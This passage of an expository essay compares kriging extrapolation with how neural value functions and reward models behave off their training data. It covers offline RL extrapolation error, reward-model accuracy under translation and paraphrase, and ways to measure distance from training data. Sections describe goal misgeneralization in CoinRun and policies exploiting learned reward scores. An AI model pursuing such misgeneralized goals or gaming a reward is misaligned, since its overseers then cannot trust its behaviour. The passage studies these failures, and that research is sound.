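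Less formally, a property that is small compared with the range contains roughly one independent draw of the field's overall level, and one draw is not enough to estimate a variance. Drilling more boreholes only measures the same draw in finer detail. If the property keeps growing, its distant parts act as nearly independent draws, and Bachoc shows that all the parameters can then generally be estimated.

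The effect is visible in real data. In *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model*, Li (2020) fitted an exponential model to satellite measurements of sea temperature in a three-degree square of the North Pacific. As the number of measurements rose from 400 to 2,000, the estimate of the combination became much sharper, but the range parameter remained very uncertain. In *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models*, Tang, Zhang and Banerjee (2019) showed that the theorem still holds when the measurements are noisy. Noise also makes the estimate of the combination improve more slowly. For the exponential model on a line, halving the error takes about 16 times as many observations with noise, compared with 4 times as many without it.

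None of this matters much for filling in gaps on a map. Stein (1988), in *Asymptotically Efficient Prediction of a Random Field with a Misspecified Covariance Function*, found that as observations close in on a point, predictions there can become as good as the best possible even with the wrong covariance, provided it is equivalent to the true one. According to Bachoc, Stein later connected this to a principle he called Jeffreys's law, that things we can never learn much about can't be very important for prediction. But the principle doesn't carry over to predictions beyond the edge of the data, where the sill and the range parameter matter separately.

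The theorem also covers only three dimensions or fewer. Li, Sun and Zhu (2022), in *Fixed-domain Posterior Contraction Rates for Spatial Gaussian Process Model with Nugget*, summarise the results for higher dimensions. In five or more, methods exist that recover both the sill and the range parameter. In four, different values of these parameters no longer give equivalent models, but finding a method that recovers them needed further work. A language model's internal representation has thousands of dimensions, so Zhang's theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

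The positive results offer limited reassurance because they require observations that fill the region, and a cube in 4,096 dimensions has $2^{4096}$ corners, too many to sample. They also require the Matérn formula to be exactly right, and there's no particular reason for human preferences to follow it. A bounded region contains no pairs of points farther apart than its width, so only the formula connects behavior at short separations to behavior at longer ones.

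If a developer collects a million more comparisons between responses like those already in the training set, the scores for such responses should improve, and their error bars can become accurate. But the width of the error bar for a very different response would still depend largely on the form of the model. Held-out examples from the same source wouldn't reveal a mistake, because both models in the table would pass that test. Comparisons of a few responses from elsewhere would help more, just as a few boreholes on the neighbouring land would.

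### Fields with no sill

Both exponential models have a sill, but data from one region may not show that there is one. If the sill and the range parameter grow together, with their ratio fixed at 1, the semivariogram approaches the straight line $\gamma(h)=h$. The variance at a distance $h$ beyond the last observation is then $2h$. At a distance of 0.01 it is 0.0200, the same as for the model with a sill of 4, but at 10 it is 20, and it keeps growing with distance.

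Geostatisticians call a field of this kind *intrinsic*. Its model specifies how much two places are likely to differ but leaves the overall level undefined, so predictions have no mean to return to. The simplest example is a random walk, where the best prediction of any future position is the present position, and the uncertainty keeps growing the further ahead you predict.

*Intrinsic Whittle-Matérn Fields and Sparse Spatial Extremes* (Bolin, Braunsteins and colleagues, 2025) describes how predictions from such models behave far from the data. If the semivariogram grows in proportion to $h^b$, with $b$ between 0 and 2, the variance grows as the distance from the data to the power $b$. The gap between the prediction and the field's estimated long-run average changes as that distance to the power $b-1$. The prediction therefore slowly returns to the average if $b$ is below 1, keeps a constant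 gap if $b$ is 1, and moves ever further away if $b$ is above 1, as though continuing a trend.

These differences can change a decision. Suppose the last observed value is 8, the mean (where the model has one) is 6, and a cautious agent scores each option by its prediction minus two standard deviations. For an option at distance 10:

| Model | Prediction | Standard deviation | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
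| Sill 1, range parameter 1 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Sill 4, range parameter 4 | 6.16 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| No sill, slope 1 | 8.00 | 4.47 | −0.94 |

If the alternative is a guaranteed reward of 3, the agent takes the distant option under the first model and refuses it under the other two. Dense data from one small region could hardly distinguish the three models.

Bolin and colleagues compared models with and without a sill on records of kidney function from 300 patients in Salford, England. They repeatedly hid the later part of a patient's record and predicted the next tenth of it. Models with a sill tended to have narrower error bars but were often strongly biased. The model whose semivariogram eventually grows in a straight line did best overall. It got 0.162 on a standard score for predicted distributions, where lower is better, against 0.167 and 0.172 for the two models with a sill. The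 intrinsic model with the fastest growth did worst, at 0.179. The differences are fairly small, and the predictions reach only a short way past the data, so these results don't establish that intrinsic models are better in general.

A value function's variance can't grow forever if rewards are bounded and discounted. For example, if every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, every value lies between 0 and 100. But this range is often too wide to be useful. If the observed values lie between 60 and 70, the developer can't use the range to tell whether the error at an unfamiliar state is likely to be 2 or 20.

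### Samples taken where the values are high

Mining companies drill more holes where they expect rich ore. Uneven coverage alone doesn't invalidate kriging's formulas, which still hold if the holes follow a road whose route has nothing to do with the ore. In *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009) examined the effects of what they call preferential sampling, in which the choice of sites depends statistically on the values themselves.

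Write $S$ for the field, $X$ for the sites and $Y$ for the measurements. If the choice of sites is independent of the field, the joint probability is

$$p(S,X,Y) = p(S)\,p(X)\,p(Y \mid S,X).$$

The factor $p(X)$ doesn't contain $S$, so an analyst studying the field can ignore how the sites were chosen. Under preferential sampling, the factor becomes $p(X \mid S)$. Where boreholes were and weren't drilled is then evidence about the ore, but standard kriging ignores it.

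Diggle and colleagues simulated a field on a square, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. They made the chance of sampling a place rise about sevenfold for each unit increase in the field's value. Kriging from 100 sites chosen this way overestimated the value near the centre of the square by about 1.05 on average. The bias was close to zero when the sites were random, or when they were equally clustered but independent of the field. Sampling mostly high values also made the estimated semivariogram too low, because the sampled values covered a narrower range. An error bar based on that semivariogram would be too narrow, and it would be centred on a prediction that was too high.

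The size of the bias depends on how strongly the sampling favours certain values. A second simulation used settings estimated from a bio-monitoring survey in Galicia, Spain. Its sampling favoured low values less strongly, and its measurements were noisy. The bias was about −0.11, or 0.3 standard deviations of the field, compared with 0.9 standard deviations in the first simulation.

*On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of the harm from preferential sampling can be avoided when the measured quantity and the logarithm of the sampling rate are correlated Gaussian fields. For any two sampled sites, this preference raises both expected values by the same amount and leaves the variance of their difference unchanged. The usual estimate of the semivariogram uses only differences, so it converges to the true semivariogram as the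 region grows. The estimated effects of measured influences, such as the slope of the ground, also converge to their true values, and only the estimate of the overall level remains biased.

This seems to contradict the low semivariogram that Diggle and colleagues found, probably because they used a single small square and a strong preference, which concentrated the sites on a few peaks, while the proof by Lu and colleagues requires a region that grows without limit. The estimates also depend on the method. In simulations on a small square with a true sill of 1, standard maximum likelihood gave average estimates of 0.77 to 0.84. Methods based on differences between pairs of sites gave 0.92 to 1.03, but their estimates varied more from one simulation to the next.

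The remaining bias is in the estimate of the overall level, which matters most far from the data because kriging with a constant mean returns to that estimate there. Lu and colleagues correct the bias by checking whether sites with close neighbours tend to have higher values than other sites. If they do, the sampling probably favoured high values. Another approach is to model the field and the choice of sites together. Da Silva and Gamerman (2022) develop it further in *Exact Bayesian Inference for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling*. This approach can correct the predictions directly, but the analyst has to specify how the choice of sites depended on the field.

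A reinforcement-learning agent also collects most of its data where it expects high rewards. Unlike the mining company, though, the agent may choose each action using only the data already in its log, and perhaps some random numbers. If it does, its choices depend on the true values only through data that the analyst also has, so the analyst can ignore the factor for those choices in the joint probability. A Gaussian process fitted by maximum likelihood to the complete log then needs no correction for the agent's choices, provided that the Gaussian process model is right.

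That protection disappears if the developer deletes the unsuccessful early episodes, or if the choices depended on knowledge that isn't in the log. Plant operators may avoid a temperature because it damaged a pump years before anyone kept electronic records. People who write demonstrations for a chatbot leave out bad answers because they already know they are bad.

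## How neural value estimates behave outside their data

A kriging prediction far from every borehole depends on a mean and a semivariogram that the geologist has chosen and can inspect. A neural network also returns a number for every input, but its developers rarely choose what that number should be where they have no data. The number depends on the architecture, the loss and how training happened to go. Researchers have found two main patterns. The output either continues in a straight line or drifts towards a constant.

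### Straight lines and false confidence

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs. Each one outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network therefore computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Training places the creases where they reduce the error on the data, and beyond the last crease the slope is constant.

Every ReLU network must therefore become linear eventually, but that could happen a very long way out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it happens soon. Their theorem covers a network $f$ with two layers, trained on squared error in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitesimal training steps. Start at the origin and move in any direction $v$. Then, for any further step $h$,

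$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The average slope over the step comes within $\epsilon$ of $\beta_v$ at a distance proportional to $1/\epsilon$. The researchers also trained ordinary finite networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

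Such a network can be accurate far from its training data only if the true function is nearly linear along rays from the origin. Even if the function is linear, the network needs training data that extend in every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant, or let some inputs take only one sign, the errors outside the data were much larger. Plant logs often have similar gaps. If operators always open a valve when the temperature rises, the log has no records of a high temperature with the valve shut, and a network may extrapolate wrongly there even if the true relation is linear.

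*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) considers the case of $y = x^2$ with training inputs from −3 to 3. The slope at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line $6x-9$. That gives 27 at an input of 6, where the true value is 36, and about 1,200 at an input of 200, where the true value is 40,000. Modern language models often use smoother units called GELUs, but a GELU network also extrapolates in straight lines, and one returned about 1,100 at 200. A network of sigmoid units, which have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Kriging predictions with a known mean of 3, the average of $x^2$ over the training range, would return towards 3. At an input of 6 the straight line is probably the better guess. But the kriging variance would rise towards the sill, while nothing in the network's output shows that its prediction has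 become less reliable. The closest geostatistical equivalent to the network is an intrinsic field whose predictions continue a trend, but its variance also keeps growing away from the data.

A classifier whose outputs follow straight lines far from its data becomes falsely confident there. It computes one output per class and converts the outputs into probabilities. With two classes, the probability depends on the gap between the outputs through $\sigma$, the same function that the Bradley–Terry model uses. If the gap widens by 0.1 for each unit of distance, the classifier is 73% confident at distance 10, 99.3% at distance 50 and 99.995% at distance 100. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical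 slopes in the outermost regions. Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the outputs by a constant, but the classifier still reaches the same confidence at a greater distance.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, unlike a ReLU network, gives every class nearly the same probability far from the training data. The network adds up bumps of the form $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, each centred on a training example $x_l$, and these bumps vanish far from all the examples. Simple kriging has the same structure, since its prediction is the mean plus a weighted sum of correlations with the data points. However, the theorem about ReLU networks applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded.

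### Drift to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks with many inputs, mostly image classifiers, on eight datasets. They used increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, sketches in place of photographs, or reviews by different customers. The predictions tended to move towards a single constant, usually close to the best prediction a network could make while ignoring its input. For squared error, that best prediction is the average of the training labels.

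Their explanation is that the later layers respond mainly to the few patterns that matter in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its internal signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. The group measured this shrinkage in several networks and found that the output from the biases alone was close to the best single prediction for all inputs.

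When predictions drift to the average reward for each action, an agent can become cautious without estimating its uncertainty. In one experiment, an agent looked at an image and either named one of ten classes or abstained. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. The average reward for naming a particular class is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so an agent whose predictions drift to the averages will abstain. The agent that predicted rewards did abstain more often as the images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never did. The caution depends on the scoring, though. If a wrong answer lost only 0.1 points, the average for naming a class would be +0.01, and the same drift would make the agent guess.

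There were two exceptions. A network that estimated people's ages drifted to the average when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher and higher ages when they were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The other exception was images of digits that an algorithm had altered to fool a network. They moved its predictions away from the constant and produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits. This second exception matters more for reward models, because training a policy against a learned score is also a search for inputs that produce a particular output. Experiments with random noise may therefore be a poor guide to what such a search will find.

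### Which pattern to expect

Rocha and colleagues argue that both results are correct under different conditions. They expect a network's output to follow a straight line if the network has few input variables, an unbounded output and no normalisation layers (layers that rescale the signals inside the network). They expect the output to drift to a constant when there are many input variables, when normalisation limits the signals, or when the outputs are probabilities, which can't grow without limit.

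The account is plausible, but the last two conditions don't guarantee a constant. A probability can't exceed 1, but under the theorem by Hein and colleagues it can still approach 1, which is far from the average of the training labels. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends in networks with and without normalisation layers. High-dimensional inputs are probably the most important of the three conditions, as long as nobody has optimised the inputs to produce extreme outputs.

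Rocha and colleagues call a constant prediction more dangerous in some respects than one that keeps growing, because an ordinary-looking value arouses less suspicion. That is true if a person inspects the predictions. But an agent that picks the option with the highest predicted value will favor options whose predictions keep rising in a straight line, and may pass over those whose predictions stay near an average.

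Both patterns differ from kriging's return to the mean, which happens at a rate that depends on a distance and a range the analyst can state. The network's drift depends instead on how strongly an input activates its internal features. Kriging also supplies a variance. Some of the networks that Kang and colleagues trained predicted a standard deviation as well as a mean, and in most tests the predicted standard deviation rose as the inputs became less familiar. A standard reward model or value function doesn't output a measure of uncertainty.

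### Value functions and the edge of the allowed range

The value function of a simulated robot usually meets the conditions for extrapolating in straight lines, because its input is a short list of joint angles, speeds and motor commands, and its output is unbounded. If each motor command must lie between −1 and 1, and the estimated value is linear in the commands, the estimate is highest at a corner of the allowed box, where every motor that affects it runs at full power in one direction or the other.

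*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested this on four standard logs of simulated control tasks. The researchers fitted a value function to the logged actions, then trained a policy to find the action with the highest estimated value in each state. They compared the sizes of the actions, where 1 is the largest size possible:

| Log | Logged actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalisation |
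|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The value functions were trained without ever taking a maximum over actions, so their preference for extreme actions came from how they extrapolated. It would be surprising if all four tasks required actions so much larger than those in the logs, although full power is sometimes the right choice and these figures don't measure the true value of the extreme actions.

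Layer normalisation recentres and rescales the signals in a hidden layer for each input. This bounds the output in terms of the size of the network's weights, so the estimated value can no longer grow without limit. As the last column shows, it hardly changed which actions ranked highest. A toy problem in the same paper shows why. The true value was proportional to the distance from the centre of a square, and the training data covered only a central disc. Without layer normalisation, the network greatly overestimated the values outside the disc. With it, the overestimates were smaller, but the predictions outside were still higher than those inside. The true values are also higher outside in this example, so the ordering is not itself an error. But an agent learning from a fixed log would still choose actions that nobody had tried, based on a trend at the edge of the data. Combining layer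 normalisation with rewards multiplied by up to 100 lowered the outside predictions relative to the inside ones, apparently because the network then treated the two regions as less alike.

### How the error feeds back

The common algorithm Q-learning takes the maximum during training too. For each logged step from $s$ to $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

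The log may contain only one or two actions for a state like $s'$, but the maximum covers every action the agent could take. Training corrects the estimates for logged actions, while the network extrapolates the rest. If one of the extrapolated estimates is too high, the maximum selects it, and this winner's curse puts the error into the training target for a logged action that the network might otherwise have valued correctly.

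Take a state that leads back to itself whatever the agent does, with a reward of zero, so that every true value is zero. The log contains action A but not action B, and the network always puts B at 0.1 above A. With a discount factor of 0.99, each update sets

$$Q(A) = 0.99 \times Q(B) = 0.99 \times \big(Q(A) + 0.1\big).$$

The error at A starts at zero and grows to 0.099 after one update, about 0.95 after ten and about 6.3 after a hundred. Overestimating an action that nobody took by 0.1 eventually produces an error of 9.9 for an action with plenty of data. The error settles there because $0.99 \times (9.9 + 0.1) = 9.9$.

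The result is worse if the gap grows with the values. If each step earns a reward of 1, the true value is 100. If the network values B 0.5% above A, the estimate for A settles at about 198. If the gap is 2%, each round multiplies the estimate by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$ before adding the reward, so the estimate grows without limit.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. For a problem with finitely many states, they derived an exact equation for the error due to an incomplete log. In simplified form it is

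$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \delta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(s',a')\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the true value minus the estimate, and $\delta$ is the part that arises because the log misrepresents what follows action $a$ in state $s$. An action with perfect data of its own can therefore still have a wrong value, if it leads to states where the policy picks actions with poor data.

Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper and the algorithm DDPG, which trains a second network to choose the actions that the value function rates highest. They gave agents three different logs and no chance to act:

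- a million steps from the whole training run of another agent, with a lot of random noise in its actions to cover more possibilities
- the records of another agent as it learned, so that both agents trained on identical data at the same time
- a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three cases, the agent that learned only from logged data performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When trained on the expert's log, it quickly switched to actions the expert had never taken because it overestimated their value.

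The second log gives the most informative comparison because the two agents had the same algorithm and the same data. Neither the algorithm nor the amount of data can therefore explain why the acting agent's value estimates remained stable while the watching agent's diverged. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried that action and recorded the disappointing result. The watching agent overrated different actions, which neither agent tried.

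These results came from the standard algorithms of 2018, which were not designed for fixed logs. Some of the methods that were designed for them also struggled at first. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested both kinds on Atari video games, using data from a single policy for each game. The standard algorithms did poorly, and the specialised ones failed to outperform the policy that had collected the data. Most work on offline reinforcement learning now starts from this problem, and researchers restrict the agent to familiar actions or penalise unfamiliar ones. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still begins from nearly the same equation, with an extra term for the difference between the actions the learned policy chooses and the best ones.

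### Reward models and the missing level

A reward model isn't trained with a Bellman equation, so its errors don't feed back in this way. But its training data constrain it less, because they fix only the differences between scores. If annotators have compared many ordinary answers with one another but never with a page of repeated compliments, adding 5 points to the score of every such page would leave the training loss unchanged. Whether those pages score above or below ordinary answers therefore depends on how the network generalises.

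Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how a training pair changes the score of a response outside the training set. They assumed that the language model's last hidden layer turns each response into a fixed list of features $\mathbf{h}$, and that training adjusts only the weights that turn the features into a score. One small training step on a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ then changes the score of any other response $y$ by

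$$\Delta r(y) = k\;\mathbf{h}(y)^\top\big(\mathbf{h}(y_c)-\mathbf{h}(y_r)\big),$$

where $k$ is a positive number that doesn't depend on $y$. For example, let the chosen response have features (2, 1) and the rejected one (1, 1). The step raises their scores by $2k$ and $k$. It also raises the score of an unseen response with features (5, 3) by $5k$, more than it raises the score of the response the annotator preferred. The pair provides no information about the second feature, so the effect of that feature remains whatever it was before training. This is straight-line extrapolation again, in the space of features. Normalisation limits how far out the features can lie, as it does for value functions, but doesn't determine which direction is good.

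A drift to a constant score wouldn't solve the problem either. Every constant score gives the same preference loss of 0.69, so no single constant is best. If an unfamiliar response produced features close to zero, its score would also be close to zero. Whether zero is a good score depends on how ordinary responses score, and the preference data don't determine their average. If ordinary responses averaged −3, the unfamiliar response would beat most of them.

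### Accuracy and calibration under shift

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested how changing the inputs affects one openly available reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, then recorded how often the model still gave the higher score to the summary that people had preferred. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

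| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changing the responses did more harm than changing the prompts. This is inconvenient because developers can choose the training prompts, but the responses change as the policy learns.

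In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of the words at random. With moderate damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With severe damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. But a model can be well calibrated on gibberish by giving each response a 50% chance of being better, so good calibration here doesn't show that it can tell which response is better. LeVine and colleagues also note that the original human preferences may no longer apply to such text. Because their test damaged both responses in a pair, it didn't measure how damage shifts a response's score relative to ordinary responses. That shift matters when a policy in training produces one strange response among several ordinary ones.

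It isn't safe to assume that a reward model's calibration will deteriorate sooner than its accuracy. On the translated prompts, accuracy was slightly lower but calibration was better. This differs from the general expectation, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states for fast prediction models, that calibration deteriorates first. The paper gives the example of a model that keeps 90% accuracy on shifted data while its calibration error rises from 3% to 15%.

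Even small changes of wording can make reward models less accurate. *reWordBench* (2025) transformed the inputs of reward models in 28 ways, including paraphrase, and found substantial drops in accuracy for both small and large models. In many cases accuracy fell below 50%, so the model preferred the worse response more often than the better one. Of the seven models that assign a score directly, the one most accurate on the original inputs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. Some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically.

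How much a given change in the input matters depends on how the reward model computes its score. Razin and colleagues compared the usual kind, which computes a score from hidden features, with an *implicit* reward model, which scores a response by how much more likely the trained language model is to write it than the original model was. In a small experiment, they trained both kinds to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both were perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the usual kind was still perfect, but the implicit kind was right only about 2% of the time, because it had learned which words to prefer and the paraphrases used other words. In larger tests with six language models, the usual kind was again more accurate on paraphrases and translations, though its accuracy dropped too. When the subject changed from general chat to mathematics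 and code, the implicit kind did as well or better, so no single ranking of inputs by distance from the training data would predict the errors of both kinds.

These tests all use responses that didn't come from the policy, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on such responses may be a poor guide to accuracy on the policy's own. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured a reward on the policy's own outputs as they changed. The reward was a language-model judge's probability that an answer was correct, calibrated on answers from other models. The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on this reward for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, so the judge never overrated the policy's answers on average. A learned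 reward therefore need not fail as soon as the policy changes, but this was a short run with a small model, and questions with an answer key are probably easier to judge than advice or essays.

### When the data fit two goals

Some of these errors are harder to guard against because they occur without strange inputs or extreme values. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, so only its pursuit of the intended goal had failed.

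Two value functions can fit the training levels equally well. One gives each state the value $0.99^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps to the coin, and the other uses the same formula with the number of steps to the end of the level. The coin is always at the end in training, so the functions are equal in every training state and no amount of play on such levels would distinguish them. If the coin is instead 10 steps to the agent's left and the end is 20 steps to its right, a step to the right lowers the first value from 0.904 to 0.895 and raises the second from 0.818 to 0.826. Both functions give ordinary values, but an agent maximizing the first would go left and one maximizing the second would go right.

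Rocha and colleagues describe the general condition that the network must be able to represent the right function and the data must single it out from the others the network can represent. A CoinRun network can represent either function, but the training levels don't determine which is right. Zhang's theorem about boreholes describes a similar difficulty, in which no amount of drilling on one property can distinguish between models that disagree about the land next door. A few levels with the coin in other places would have provided the missing evidence, but to add them, the developer would have had to know that the coin's position mattered. Those levels might not have looked unusual, because the coin, the obstacles and the end wall had all appeared in training and only their arrangement was new.

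## Measuring how far a case lies from the training data

How far the altered CoinRun levels were from the training levels depends on the measure. They were close pixel by pixel, since moving a coin changes only a few pixels. The distance from the coin to the end wall was outside the training range, but a developer would have computed it only if they already suspected that it mattered.

A distance from the training data is cruder than the kriging variance. It can rank cases by how unfamiliar they are, but it isn't in units of reward, so it can't by itself give the size of the error. To use one, a developer has to choose a space to measure in, a distance measure, and a threshold beyond which to stop relying on the estimate.

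### Choosing the space

The simplest method is to measure distance between raw inputs. This can work for a robot or an industrial plant, once the developer has put the variables on comparable scales. It works badly for text, because a paraphrase can change most of the characters while keeping the meaning.

A value function takes a state and an action, and measuring each one's distance from the training data separately can miss an unusual combination. For example, high temperatures and a shut valve may both be common in a plant's log but never occur together. A developer can catch this by measuring distance for the pair, or by comparing the action with those that operators took in similar states. The second method doesn't show whether the state itself is unfamiliar. Responses also need to be judged together with their prompts, since a refusal is ordinary after a request for a weapon design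 but odd after a request for a recipe.

For text, the usual alternative to measuring distance on the raw input is to measure it on a network's features, the numbers in one of its hidden layers. A reward model's last hidden layer is a natural choice because the model computes its score from those numbers alone. But training may have removed important differences between responses from that layer.

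### Distances computed from the data

The nearest-neighbour distance from a new point $x$ to the training points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$d(x)=\min_i \lVert x-x_i\rVert .$$

Measuring the distance to the nearest training example requires no assumption about the shape of the data, but a single stray example makes every case near it count as familiar. Averaging the distances to the nearest ten or so examples reduces this problem.

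The Mahalanobis distance compares the new point with the mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance matrix $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ of the training points:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(x-\boldsymbol\mu)} .$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the mean of the data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Suppose that temperature and valve opening, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above their means, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03. If one is one standard deviation above and the other is one below, it is 4.47. The straight-line distance from the mean is 1.41 in both cases.

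The cosine distance to the centre is $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the new point's features and the mean features. It ignores length, so features of (2, 1) and (200, 100) are equally far from any centre. This is a serious weakness for a network that extrapolates linearly, because the score can grow without limit as the features get longer in a fixed direction, while the cosine distance stays the same.

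The convex hull of the training points $x_i$ is the set of all weighted averages $\sum_i\lambda_i x_i$ with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A computer can test whether a point is in the hull by searching for such weights. This test gives a yes or no answer, but the distance from an outside point to the hull also measures how far outside it lies.

### Distances learned by a network

Searching a large log for the nearest record takes time, and Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, trained a network $g(s,\hat a)$ to estimate a distance directly. They take a logged state $s$ and action $a$, draw a random action $\hat a$, and train the network to predict the distance between the two actions from $s$ and $\hat a$ alone:

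$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat a}\Big[\big(\lVert a-\hat a\rVert-g(s,\hat a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The network isn't given the logged action, so its best prediction is the average distance from $\hat a$ to the actions logged in that state. In practice, few states repeat exactly, so the network averages over similar ones. The researchers drew 20 random actions for each record from a range three times as wide as the allowed range, so that the network would also learn distances around its edges.

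An average distance behaves differently from a nearest distance. Suppose that half the logged actions in some state are −0.8 and half are 0.8:

| Candidate action | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Distance outside the convex hull | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average distance, as learned by $g$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Only the nearest-neighbour distance ranks the untried action 0 as the least familiar, while the Mahalanobis distance ranks it as the most familiar. If the actions steer a car around a tree, with −0.8 for left and 0.8 for right, action 0 would drive the car straight into the tree.

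Random network distillation replaces geometry with a prediction error. A developer fixes a target network $T$, trains a second network $P$ to reproduce its output on the training inputs, and measures how unfamiliar a new input is by

$$u(x)=\lVert P(x)-T(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Researchers first used this error as a curiosity bonus, which draws an agent towards unfamiliar states, while *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts it from the scores of unfamiliar responses. A toy case shows that the error can catch some new inputs and miss others. Suppose the target is $2x_1+3x_2$ and the predictor has the same form, with both weights starting at zero. If $x_2$ is zero in all the training data, the predictor learns the first weight and leaves the second at zero. The squared error at (1, 1) is then 9, which marks the input as new. The error at (1000, 0) is zero, however far that is from the data, because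 the predictor matches the target wherever $x_2$ is zero.

Real networks can have the same problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports an experiment on school mathematics problems in which larger predictors had about half the reconstruction error of smaller ones but were worse at steering selection away from bad answers. With 512 candidate answers, accuracy was 78% to 80% with the larger predictors and 81% to 82% with the smaller ones. The choice of target mattered more than predictor size. With the same penalty weight, accuracy was 81.0% when the target was the reward model's own features and 74.9% when it was a randomly initialised network.

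### Setting a threshold by cross-validation

Ecologists have to decide where to trust a model when they predict soil or vegetation for places nobody has sampled. One global map of soil worms, for example, covered central Africa without any samples from there. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, describe a way to mark the *area of applicability*, where a model's cross-validation error holds on average. They measure distance between environmental conditions, not between places on the map, so two valleys on different continents can be close.

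Cross-validation splits the data into groups called folds, trains the model on all but one of them and measures its error on the fold left out. In an invented example, a plant has three records of temperature and valve opening, each in its own fold. The first step is to subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which is 10 for both variables. The second is to multiply each variable by its importance, which Meyer and Pebesma measure by how much the model's error rises when they shuffle that variable's values. In this example, temperature has an importance of 2 and valve opening has 1.

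| Record | Temperature (degrees) | Valve opening (%) | After scaling | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 30 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| B | 170 | 20 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| C | 180 | 40 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The third step divides a new case's distance to its nearest record by the average distance $\bar d$ between all pairs of records. The result is the dissimilarity index:

$$\mathrm{DI}(x)=\frac{\min_i\lVert x-x_i\rVert}{\bar d}.$$

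The three distances are 2.24 from A to B, 2.83 from B to C and 4.12 from A to C, so $\bar d$ is 3.06.

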